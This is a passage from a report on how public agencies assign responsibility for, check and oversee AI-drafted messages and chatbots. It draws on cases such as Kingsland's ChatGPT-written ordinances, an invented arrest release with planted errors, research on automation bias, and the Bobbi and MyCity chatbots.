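| Lexipol | Should verify facts against independent sources | No specific duty | Approves tools, uses and groups of users |
| Milwaukee | Must verify content before sharing it publicly | No specific duty | Approves tools, uses and groups of users |
| Sacramento | Must review text for accuracy | Approves finished products | Not mentioned in the rules on generative AI |
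| Future Policing Institute | Writes the specific parts, checks the whole and informs the approving supervisor | Enforces the policy once aware that AI was used | Approves exceptions, such as entering confidential data |

All four make the person using the AI mainly responsible. Milwaukee is the clearest about public messages. Its members must thoroughly fact-check AI content and verify that it is accurate, appropriate and within policy "before it is used or shared publicly". But "members" could mean several people. If an officer drafts a post with AI and a lieutenant publishes it, each may assume the other checked it, and the policy doesn't say which of them is the responsible author.

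Milwaukee also kept Lexipol's line that members should not represent AI-generated content as their own original work. Arizona's state police instead declare the trooper the author. Milwaukee's approach is more honest. An employee can take full responsibility for a model's paragraph without pretending to have written it, just as an editor can answer for an article someone else wrote.

The Sacramento Police Department requires supervisor approval before an employee uses a finished product that AI created or altered "for official law enforcement purposes". That phrase probably covers an arrest release but might not cover a recruitment post. A supervisor can also approve a text without knowing whether it is true, and none of the four policies requires the drafter to consult the subject expert. Their instructions are to check reliable sources or to review for accuracy, which a hurried employee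 can take to mean a quick web search.

The Future Policing Institute proposes dividing the text between AI and the human writer. It recommends that users limit AI to the introduction and background and write anything about a specific problem, place or person themselves, because that is where embellishments and fabrications cause harm. In a storm warning, a model could draft the general advice on preparing a bag while the emergency manager writes the street names. A model could draft little of an arrest release, which is nearly all specifics. The institute's policy also bars using language models to document criminal incidents with a named suspect unless the department has approved it. This rule seems to be intended for reports, but it arguably covers arrest releases too.

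The supervisor's duty in that model policy begins only when the supervisor learns that AI was involved, so it depends on the drafter being honest about using it. The policy at least gives the supervisor a duty, whereas the police chiefs' association lists "communication and community engagement" among the uses of AI in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) in Policing* without naming anyone responsible for the text.

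In a workable division of duties for an arrest release, the public information officer would be the responsible author, the detective would confirm the facts, and a commander would approve the release. The chief would be responsible for the tool and the staffing. A small town can't fill all those roles, but it can usually find one other person who knows the subject.

### Kingsland, Georgia

In Kingsland, the city manager, Lee Spell, did most of these jobs alone. According to Transformer, the reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused, and a handful sent screenshots. Spell handed over all 1,974 sessions from his free ChatGPT account, dating from November 2023 to September 2026. Kingsland stands out for its openness, but its records don't show whether Spell relied on ChatGPT more than managers elsewhere did.

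On December 23, 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT a set of data center rules proposed in DeKalb County and told it to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the document Spell submitted, including the standards for water and noise. One council member praised the ordinance but admitted, "I don't know who put it together", before the council passed it 3–0 in March 2026.

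Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), summarizing Hsieh's findings, reports that the ordinance confined large data centers to light and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland has no heavy industrial district. The city also held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that this ordinance may not have needed one. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the council later rescinded it.

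A package of rules on water backflow came about in much the same way, according to Raw Story. ChatGPT offered to add a full ordinance, then a resolution setting the fees, then a guide for staff, and Spell answered "yes" each time. Two weeks later the city adopted the package almost unchanged. It included a $25 annual registration fee, which the water superintendent later told Hsieh should have been charged only once. Downing adds that the superintendent didn't recognize another fee.

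Spell defended the city's use of ChatGPT by telling Hsieh that every ordinance receives human review, and that the city will use ChatGPT's text unedited if it meets the need, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). The same account says some sessions lasted as little as three minutes before the text went onto the council's agenda. An anti-discrimination policy came from a single prompt and passed four days later with only the contact details changed. A short session doesn't prove that nobody read the result, since Spell could have read it afterwards. But a general assurance of review leaves out who reviewed the text and what they compared it with.

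Of the four readings, Spell's practice clearly meets the weakest, because he submitted the ordinances himself. If his account is right, someone also read them. The amount of editing varied, and for the anti-discrimination policy it meant filling in details such as a phone number. Spell made a real contribution to the data center and water rules by supplying the purpose and a source text, but they fail the strongest reading, because anyone able to defend each sentence would have known that the heavy industrial district didn't exist. The council's vote was also a form of human approval, but its members didn't know who or what had written the text.

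Guilfoil's rules apply only loosely to the ordinance, which is a law and not a message. They fit Spell's correspondence better. He learned about the missing hearing in April from Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local environmental group. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound[ing] like we broke the law". *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) describes emails to outraged constituents, but Raw Story identifies only Floore as a recipient.

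Spell may well have been the author of that email even on the strongest reading. He already had some text, knew the facts and had a purpose. He wanted the wording to hide a problem, and a model can help with that as readily as with grammar. The authorship rule can only make sure that someone has to answer for a message, not that the message is candid.

The errors in the ordinances had a simpler remedy. Spell needed only a rule that the person who runs a service reads any text about it, not a better model or a new committee. The water superintendent spotted the wrong fee when a reporter asked, and could presumably have done so before the vote. Someone who worked with the zoning map could have spotted the missing district.

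### When the named person only takes the blame

An agency can also name someone to protect itself. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. She argues that the human operator protects the technological system by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

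Suppose a town hall clerk who used to write ten replies a day now has to send forty, with AI drafting them. Policy requires the clerk to verify every fact. If one reply gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, the clerk has broken the policy, but the manager who quadrupled the workload has complied with it. The Milwaukee Police Department warns that negligence in fact-checking can violate department policy, but it doesn't give members a set amount of time to do it.

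According to Range Media, Bellingham's IT director, Don Burdick, said that employees who review a chatbot's output before sending it assume responsibility for the content. He also saw this as a reason not to disclose the use of AI. The linguist Emily Bender took nearly the opposite view, calling the output of such models "not text that anybody has accountability for". Burdick is right that a person can take responsibility for words a machine produced, but only if they actually review them, and the people with the most reason to use AI often have the least time to do so. After staffing cuts, Everett's communications team turned to AI to help "generate enough content", the city's mayor told Cascade PBS and KNKX.

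Public messages are easier to oversee than some of Elish's examples, which include the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner whose crew had only minutes to understand the situation after the automation returned control to them. A press release can wait until someone has checked it, and the pressure to hurry comes from workloads and deadlines, most of which managers set. Storm warnings are the exception because they are urgent, but an agency can save time by approving templates in advance, so that staff only have to check the place, the time and the instruction before sending one.

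The objection is a good argument that naming someone isn't enough, but not that agencies should stop doing it. The responsible author needs time to check, so an agency has to count checking as work when it decides how many messages one person can handle. The author also needs the sources, because a spokesperson who can't see the arrest log or reach the detective can only judge whether the draft sounds plausible. Even a reviewer with enough time and the sources will miss some errors, so the name doesn't guarantee accuracy.

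The person responsible for a message also needs the authority to refuse to send it. Milwaukee Police Department comes close to this when it says that human operators must be able to override AI decisions, but that sentence concerns law enforcement action, and it is easier to overrule software than a boss. The Bellingham employee who answered the snowplow complaint should have been free to send a shorter reply, or none that evening, if nobody could confirm where the plows had been.

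Spell doesn't fit the crumple zone very well, because he ran the city, chose the tool and could have held back any draft, though he was plainly short of time. The greater concern is a lower-ranking employee who can't say no. The reporters who obtained the Washington chat logs withheld the names of individual staff because they reasoned that city leaders are responsible for how their employees use AI. An agency can write the same principle into its procedure. If a chief wants a release out in ten minutes and the information officer can't reach the detective, the information officer should be able to hold it. If the chief publishes it anyway, the chief becomes the responsible author and should be named in the file.

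## Checking a draft before it is released

An information officer's authority to hold back a release is useful only if the officer can tell when something in it is wrong. A model's errors read as smoothly as its accurate statements, so the officer has to compare the draft with the records it is based on.

### An arrest release with three errors

Suppose police in Eastbrook, an invented town, arrest a man on a Tuesday night in March. The next morning the information officer gives a model the dispatch log and the arresting officer's report, and asks for a release. It produces this draft:

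> EASTBROOK, March 4. Eastbrook police arrested a local man on Tuesday night after he broke into a garage on Alder Street and stole power tools worth about $600. A neighbor called police at 10:52 p.m. to report a man carrying a large bag from the garage. Officers stopped Thomas Harlan, 34, of Eastbrook, two blocks away at 11:05 p.m. and recovered a drill and two saws. They arrested Harlan on suspicion of burglary and took him to the Eastbrook police station. No one reported any injuries. The investigation is continuing. Police ask residents to lock their garages at night. Anyone with video from the area between 10 p.m. and midnight should call Detective Maria Osei at 555-0142.

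The draft has three serious errors. The garage is on Alder Court, and Eastbrook also has an Alder Street. The first sentence treats Harlan's guilt as a fact. The draft also leaves out that the department released Harlan without charge at 6:15 a.m., which appears only in the booking log that nobody gave the model.

### The check in order

1. Collect the records before opening the draft. For an arrest these are the dispatch log, the arrest report, the booking log and anything the prosecutor has filed. The reviewer should pull them from the systems that hold them and not reuse the drafter's bundle, because a record missing from the bundle leaves a fact missing from the draft.
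2. Split the draft into separate claims. The sentence about the stop contains Harlan's name, age and hometown, the place and the time, and any of them could be wrong while the others are right.
3. Trace each claim to a line in a record. If there is no such line, the claim comes out unless someone who knows confirms it, and the reviewer notes who that was.
4. Compare names, charges, times, places and instructions with the records letter by letter, and dial any phone number. Readers identify people by these details and act on them. Alder Street fails here.
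5. Look for omissions and for wording that presumes guilt. This means going back through the records and asking what a reader would need that the draft lacks.
6. Check translations and images. Someone who reads the language compares the translation with the corrected English, since a phrase like "on suspicion of" is easy to lose. The reviewer compares each photo with the original file, a step that would have exposed the altered photo in Westbrook.
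7. Approve or reject the draft. If anyone changes a sentence after approval, that sentence goes through the check again.

For the Eastbrook draft, the main results look like this:

| Claim in the draft | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbor called at 10:52 p.m. | Dispatch log: 10:52 p.m. | Keep |
| The garage is on Alder Street | Dispatch log: Alder Court | Correct |
| Harlan broke in and stole tools | Arrest report: arrested on suspicion of burglary | Reword |
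| The tools are worth about $600 | Arrest report: the owner's estimate | Keep, and credit the owner |
| Officers stopped Harlan at 11:05 p.m. | Arrest report: 11:05 p.m. | Keep |
| Nothing about Harlan's release | Booking log: released at 6:15 a.m., no charge | Add |

A reviewer could trace every sentence in the draft correctly and still miss the last row. The corrected release would open by reporting that police arrested a man on suspicion of burglary on Alder Court and released him the next morning without charge. The records can't settle whether to name Harlan at all, so the approver has to decide that under the department's policy on naming people who haven't been charged.

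### What reviewers catch and what they miss

The closest evidence comes from police reports. Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 92 supervisors, all sergeants or above, to rate 80 reports without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. Across 354 evaluations, the supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038) but approved them at the same rate as the others, about 22 percent. They did no better than chance when guessing which reports involved AI.

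These supervisors turned down nearly four reports in five, so they weren't rubber-stamping. But their standards for approval gave too little weight to AI's effect on the text. The drafting tool worked only from a transcript, so it missed whatever nobody had said aloud. The supervisors noticed that its reports were less complete but approved them as often as the rest. The experiment doesn't give a catch rate, which is also hard to measure in daily use. When EFF examined Axon's Draft One, the product kept no record of which words the AI had written, so nobody could measure how often officers corrected them.

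An error can also change what a reader remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. False details in some of the reports distorted people's memory and perception of the incident, especially among those who identified strongly with the police. Actively looking for errors and watching the body-camera footage both helped. The team describes these safeguards as "largely effective" in the journal abstract but as partial protection in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). For a press office, the result favors asking reviewers to look for errors and giving them the evidence to check against, rather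 than asking for a general read.

Smooth prose seems to discourage editing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors who didn't know where a scientific abstract came from changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human ones, and rated the AI versions as more readable. Authors with doctorates, however, edited the AI abstracts more than the human ones. The AI abstracts may have simply needed less work, so lighter editing doesn't prove that anyone missed an error.

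*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) gives more direct evidence, because its drafts contained known mistakes. Beginners revised AI-written audio descriptions of videos for blind viewers. They fixed obvious gaps, but most kept some subtle errors, and the draft's wording influenced how they described a scene. One detail, about chili sauce, came from the video's YouTube description, which the model had received but the editors couldn't see. An information officer who gets a draft without the prompt and documents behind it also can't check where its details came from.

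Experienced professionals can also miss errors in AI-written drafts. In a small study of journalists who used AI to turn articles into video scripts, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), four of the six major errors came from the AI and stayed in the scripts until filming. One script had a character "training" railings. The journalist explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." But most of these errors were faults such as empty dialogue or too few facts, rather than false statements about anyone.

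### Automation bias and the evidence from medicine

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can be strong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

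Other experiments found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0 percent of a general public sample and 3.9 percent of West Point cadets followed incorrect AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Differences in how hard the advice was to check may explain part of the gap between experiments. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

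Doctors' messages to patients are more like a town hall's letters than mammograms are. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated tool to count errors in 1,570 AI drafts. The drafts clinicians used had 0.27 errors on average, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians seem to have picked out the better drafts fairly well. A few kinds of omission were more common in the drafts they used. For example, failing to direct a patient to more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more common, a difference of only one or two messages among the 132 used drafts.

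Anchoring also occurs when people check drafts. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports a test of GPT-4, now several generations old, with 100 simulated cancer patients. The replies doctors wrote on their own differed in content from both the AI drafts and the replies they wrote with AI help. If left unedited, 7.7 percent of the AI drafts posed a safety risk.

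An agency's catch rate may not match any of these medical figures. A radiologist has to interpret an ambiguous image, whereas an information officer can look up Alder Court in seconds, which should make errors easier to catch. But a doctor understands the medicine and often knows the patient, while an information officer usually wasn't at the scene. Anchoring on a draft is the finding most likely to apply to agencies, because it also appeared among the people editing video descriptions.

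### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that governments shouldn't count on human review at all. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts them. People are bad at noticing an algorithm's mistakes, and they often override it when it is right. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify an algorithm's output. Police in London, for instance, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

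Green also objects that the promise of review makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. When the tool fails, the blame moves from the leaders who bought it to the employee who was supposed to catch the error, much like what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green would require an agency to justify using the tool in writing, show evidence that people can oversee it, and win public approval before adopting it.

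Most of Green's examples involve predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Overseers can't look up the answer, so they have to predict more accurately than a system the agency bought because it predicts better than people do. An arrest release is easier to check because the street and the charge are already in a record. This is a good reply to Green, but only for facts that someone traces to the record. Reviewers still have to judge the machine's decisions about tone, emphasis and what to leave out.

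Other researchers accept much of the criticism and ask what conditions make oversight work, as Sterz and colleagues did in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). Gaube, Langer and colleagues, in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), measure oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. In their framework, effective oversight depends on the overseer's knowledge and motivation, tools that make errors visible, and an organisation that provides time and clear duties. They also warn that bad design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

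Their framework describes what an agency should arrange, but it includes no experiment showing that a press office following it will catch more errors. Green's demand for evidence has therefore not been met. A policy that promises human review shouldn't reassure anyone until the agency has measured what its reviewers catch.

### How reliable the models are now

Models make far fewer simple mistakes than they did when Green wrote, but they still make some. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photo. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each to get credit for a group, the five averaged 85.8 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2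 Astra, reached 92.4 percent.

These questions are harder for models than everyday ones because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had answered wrongly. About three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, and none of the tasks was to draft a release, but the kinds of error are still instructive. In 40 percent of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or wrong in a single element. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked a changed detail. Writing Alder Street for Alder Court would be a similar error.

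Rare errors are easy to miss because a reviewer who has checked fifty clean drafts in a row expects the next one to be clean. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones, and they missed a smaller share as cancerous cells became more common. A reviewer who can check a draft against records should do better than students judging difficult images by eye, but serious errors may well occur in fewer than one in ten drafts.

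Even a sensible reviewer has a reason to check less as models improve. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when checking is worth the time. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes of work it causes if it gets out. Checking pays only if the share of faulty drafts is above

κ / (c − R).

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and cleaning up after it takes 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a model's error rate is below that, an agency would have to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error.

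Suppose that 5 percent of drafts are faulty but the reviewer believes the figure is 0.5 percent. Since 0.5 is under the threshold, the reviewer stops checking and looks very efficient. By Lijo's formula, each draft then ends up taking about 16 minutes more than with proper checking. Those minutes don't include the harm to someone like Harlan, and counting it would lower the threshold even further.

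Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave a tenth of that rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs.

### How many errors reach the public

The table below applies assumed figures to an agency that drafts 400 messages a month with AI. In the first row, 5 percent of the drafts contain a serious error, and a single reviewer catches 70 percent of those. The reviewer therefore stops 14 of the 20 faulty drafts and misses 6.

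| Situation | Faulty drafts a month | Errors that reach the public |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 70% | 20 | 6 |
| A second, independent reviewer who also catches 70% | 20 | 1.8 |
| A second reviewer who catches 30% of what the first missed | 20 | 4.2 |
| A better model (1% faulty), and one reviewer whose catch rate falls to 40% | 4 | 2.4 |
| The same model and reviewer, with 1,200 drafts a month | 12 | 7.2 |

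A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers miss the same things. If both work from the arrest report and neither opens the booking log, neither will learn that Harlan was released without charge. Most offices would therefore probably get a figure closer to the 4.2 in the third row than to 1.8.

With the better model, 1 percent of 400 drafts are faulty, so 4 errors would get out even if nobody read the drafts, fewer than the 6 that a fairly good reviewer misses today. But an agency that finds drafting easy may also send more messages. In the last row, the extra volume and the less watchful reviewer more than cancel out the better model's gains. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a similar example, in which AI triples the number of applications an agency has to review. Even if better screening halves the agency's error rate, it approves 50 percent more harmful applications than before.

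### Ways to make the check stronger

The easiest improvement is for the reviewer to write down the key facts before seeing the draft. For Eastbrook, a list of ten facts from the records would include "released 6:15 a.m., no charge", which would make the gap in the draft obvious. Green, who doubts most forms of oversight, finds more promise in asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer.

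The list helps most with omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal drafting, argues that readers can't tell from a text what it leaves out, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. Redoing the work can take days for a legal brief, but it takes a few minutes for an arrest release if the reviewer has the records.

Experiments with AI checkers support this order of work. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from some clinical notes and added or altered facts in others. They then scored how well AI checkers distinguished the flawed notes from the clean versions, where 0.5 is chance. The checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note worked better, but the two versions of that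 method still found only 24.6 and 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions. The gap between omissions and other errors may be smaller for human checkers. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors.

Source links connect each claim to the line in the record that supports it, so reviewers can trace claims faster. In Lijo's model, making drafts easier to check reduces the number of errors released, while making the AI more accurate mainly saves time until it is accurate enough to use without checking. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), on AI that analyzes police video, adds that fairness is also at stake, because a person who wants to contest an AI-generated claim needs the footage it cites. However, links don't show what a draft leaves out, and a reviewer may assume that a link supports the sentence without opening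 it.

A second reader takes the most staff time, so it makes sense only for high-stakes messages. To keep the two checks independent, the second reader should start from the records, not the first reader's marked-up copy. Either reader should be able to stop the release, which avoids a problem with majority votes. When cancerous cells were rarest in the blood-cell data, a majority vote of seven students missed more of them than a typical student did, because the students tended to make the same mistake. Even when either reader can stop a release, each may still relax and count on the other.

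An AI system can serve as an extra reader but shouldn't replace the human one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal to a busy press office.

The number of drafts an agency can check depends on how long each check takes. Four hundred drafts a month is about 19 per working day, which takes nearly five hours a day at 15 minutes per draft. A manager who assigns one person two hours a day to this work has in effect decided to release most drafts unchecked. An agency should limit the number of AI drafts to what its staff have time to check.

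In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a New York health system set no cap on drafts and generated one for every patient message, including the 80 percent that got no reply. Its 75 health professionals used 19.4 percent of the drafts, and the rest added to their reading. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which covers an analysis of 146,000 conversations, also says that faulty drafts can slow doctors down. Police may not save much time either, since the ACLU, a civil liberties group, cites an early study in which AI report tools saved officers no time.

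Practice drafts with planted errors can keep reviewers alert. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells from 20 to 50 percent among the images on which people received feedback, while keeping it at 20 percent among the unlabeled images. People then missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. A department could similarly plant errors in old releases for practice, as long as it keeps those versions out of the publishing system.

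An agency that can manage only one of these measures should choose the fact list. It needs no new software or staff, and it would have caught the most misleading error in the Eastbrook draft.

### Emergency warnings

Checking a storm or flood warning can cause harm by delaying it. In an invented example, each minute of delay leaves ten more households without time to get out, and a warning that names the wrong street leaves 200 households uninformed. If 5 percent of drafts contain that error and a check catches 70 percent of them, the check prevents 0.05 × 0.7 × 200, or 7, households from being left uninformed on average. A 30-second check is worth doing because the delay leaves only 5 households without time to get out, but a 15-minute review would leave 150. For a hurricane due the next day, the delay would do almost no harm, so the full procedure would make sense.

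Templates approved in advance avoid most of this delay. In a quiet month, staff can use a model to write the templates in plain language and translate them, then have fluent speakers correct the translations. During the flood, software should only fill in the blanks, because if a model rewrites the template, every sentence needs checking again and nobody has time to do it.

To check the blanks, one person reads the place, time and instruction aloud from the incident commander's order while another follows on the screen. This takes well under a minute and would catch an error such as "Alder Street" for "Alder Court". A lone duty officer can do the same over the phone with a dispatcher. If nobody can confirm which streets will flood, the warning should cover the wider area and tell people that the boundary may change, because people who leave unnecessarily usually lose less than people who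 wrongly stay. The full check can continue after the warning goes out, and the agency can send an update if it finds an error.

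## Deciding whether a machine may answer the public directly

A live system answers the public before staff can check the reply against a fact list or have a second person read it. When a resident asks a town's chatbot whether a parking permit covers Sundays, usually no employee ever reads the answer. By contrast, staff can fully check a flood warning built from a template a few minutes after it goes out.

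People can still oversee a live system, but they have to do it at other times. Before launch, they decide which questions it may answer and which documents it may use. During a conversation, they need a way to take over. Afterwards, they read transcripts and correct what went wrong. Someone must also be able to turn the system off.

### How the controls work

Bobbi, a police chatbot for non-emergency questions, has most of these controls. Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary launched it in November 2025. According to Salesforce, which supplied the software, Bobbi works from 91 verified articles on subjects from parking to stalking, cannot access the open internet and limits each answer to 350 words. According to Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant*, call handlers refer to the same information, and more than 200 people,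 including representatives of victim care groups, tested Bobbi during development.

A model that answers from approved articles is less likely to give another county's rules. But the forces haven't approved the answers themselves, and the model can still leave out one of three exceptions listed in an article. A mistake in an article also does more damage than a mistake by one call handler, because the model may repeat it to everyone who asks until someone corrects the text.

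Refusal rules cover what the system must not attempt. At launch, Bobbi could not take a crime report or stand in for a call to 999, the UK emergency number. The system also needs a way to hand users to staff, so that a refusal doesn't just waste their time. Bobbi passes the chat to a human operator if it can't answer or the user asks for a person, according to LBC's *Meet Bobbi, UK's first AI police assistant*.

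Some people who need a human don't ask for one. When a user mentions domestic abuse, stalking or sexual assault, the software alerts a supervisor in the background and offers the user a live chat. The operator who takes over receives a summary and the full transcript, so the user doesn't have to repeat a painful story. Salesforce describes a 16-year-old boy who typed that his father was making threats during an argument at home, where someone could have overheard a phone call. Bobbi offered to connect him to an operator, who sent police. The silent alert is the best part of this design, because a frightened person may ignore the offer of a chat or close the window.

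Voice agents on American non-emergency lines use similar triggers. Ava, a voice agent from the Seattle company Aurelian, transfers a call immediately when it detects "hot words" such as "injury" or "weapons", according to Hoodline's *AI takes the call as Waukesha and La Crosse offload 911 chatter* (2026). In Salem, Oregon, a gunshot in the background or a caller saying "dispatcher" three times also triggers a transfer, an official told Norcross (*Have a non-emergency?*, 2026). Asking for a dispatcher once should be enough to get a transfer.

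Lists of trigger words raise false alarms and miss real emergencies. An earlier keyword system at the San Diego sheriff's office mistook "fireworks" for "fire", according to Motorola Solutions, which sells a competing product. That mistake takes up a minute of a dispatcher's time. A caller who says that her husband is "in one of his moods again" uses no trigger word, and missing her could do far more harm. A language model can pick up on such a remark, but the agency has to test whether it does.

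Staff can find some of the failures afterwards by reading transcripts. Dispatchers in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, review Ava's calls every week and adjust its prompts, Hoodline reports. The chance of finding a failure depends heavily on how many transcripts staff read. Suppose a chatbot has 200 conversations a day and gives a wrong answer in 2 percent of them, or 28 a week. If staff read 50 random transcripts a week, they have about a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none of the wrong answers. They would have to read 149 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

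Rare failures are much harder to find by sampling. If the system misses an emergency once in a thousand conversations, a weekly sample of 50 will contain none of these failures in about 95 weeks out of 100. Staff should read every conversation on a high-risk topic that ended without a handover, and place test calls in which a colleague plays someone in trouble.

An agency needs to decide who can switch the system off and set a rule for when to do it. For example, a shift supervisor might be allowed to stop the system from answering questions on a topic as soon as it gives one wrong answer about a legal right, without waiting for the vendor or the mayor.

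### Whether the three rules permit it

Guilfoil's ban on delivering AI text directly to constituents seems to conflict with his permission to offer them a chatbot. The ban could be read as a rule about publishing, since his article explains it with websites, social media and newsletters, and a private chat is arguably different. The Statement of Principles from JGPR can't be read that way, because it requires a person to look at content before it is "published or offered to constituents", and an agency plainly offers a chatbot's answers to constituents.

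A better solution may be to have the software choose only among sentences that a person has already written and approved, so that a human is still the last to check the content. *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* describes a similar system built by Arlington County, Virginia (a PSAP, or public safety answering point, is a center that takes 911 calls). During a severe windstorm, the county received a surge of calls about fallen trees and power cuts. The system asked callers why they were calling, compared their words with a stored list and asked them to confirm that the call was about the storm. It directed those who confirmed to the county's online reporting page and sent those who said no to a person.

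Bobbi composes its answers, so it breaks the ban as worded, however good its 91 articles are. Guilfoil probably didn't intend this, since he also tells agencies to train software in their own methods "before deploying it in a live environment". The oversight rule should be amended to require a person to approve either each message or the limits within which a system may write its own. A named employee should be responsible for those limits, and each source article should have a responsible author, just as a press release does. The agency should use fixed text for subjects such as appeal deadlines, where one missing word can cause someone to lose money or a legal right.

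### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in the fall of 2023 to help business owners check city rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that some of its advice was illegal to follow. The chatbot failed to give the correct minimum wage, and it told users that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

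New York City officials knew the risks of letting a chatbot answer the public. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence* (2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, told a panel that an error like the one by Air Canada's chatbot, which led to a lawsuit, "can't happen to government". A contractor on the same panel recalled that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?"

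The city kept the chatbot online while fixing it. It improved some answers, appeared to limit the questions users could ask, and added a warning not to use the responses as "legal or professional advice". That warning conflicted with the chatbot's main purpose, which was to explain legal requirements to businesses. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision to leave it running "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

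By February 4, 2026, new mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended". That was 22 months after The Markup reported that it was still running. Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable", but he raised shutting it down as a way to save money, and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The wider MyCity project had cost $100 million and was "poorly managed", according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*.

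Models have improved a lot since 2023, and a current one with good source documents would make fewer of these mistakes, but a better model wouldn't have made the city respond faster. The city could have stopped the chatbot from answering questions about tips, vouchers and wages on the day the reporters published their findings, and linked to its official pages instead. The rest of the chatbot could have kept running while staff checked it.

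### Police chatbots in the United Kingdom

Bobbi has had a much better start, but its published results conflict. In July 2026 the forces said it handled about 200 conversations a day and resolved 45 percent of them without staff, according to Reading Today's *Police reveal how AI chatbot is changing the way the public reports* (2026). In October, Isle of Wight Radio's *Police AI Assistant Shortlisted For National Innovation Award* (2026) put the share at over 75 percent of more than 10,000 interactions since launch. At 200 a day, Bobbi would have passed 10,000 in under two months, so the October figures may cover only one of the forces or count interactions differently. Bobbi may also have improved, but Salesforce uses both percentages in its marketing, so neither is a firm measure.

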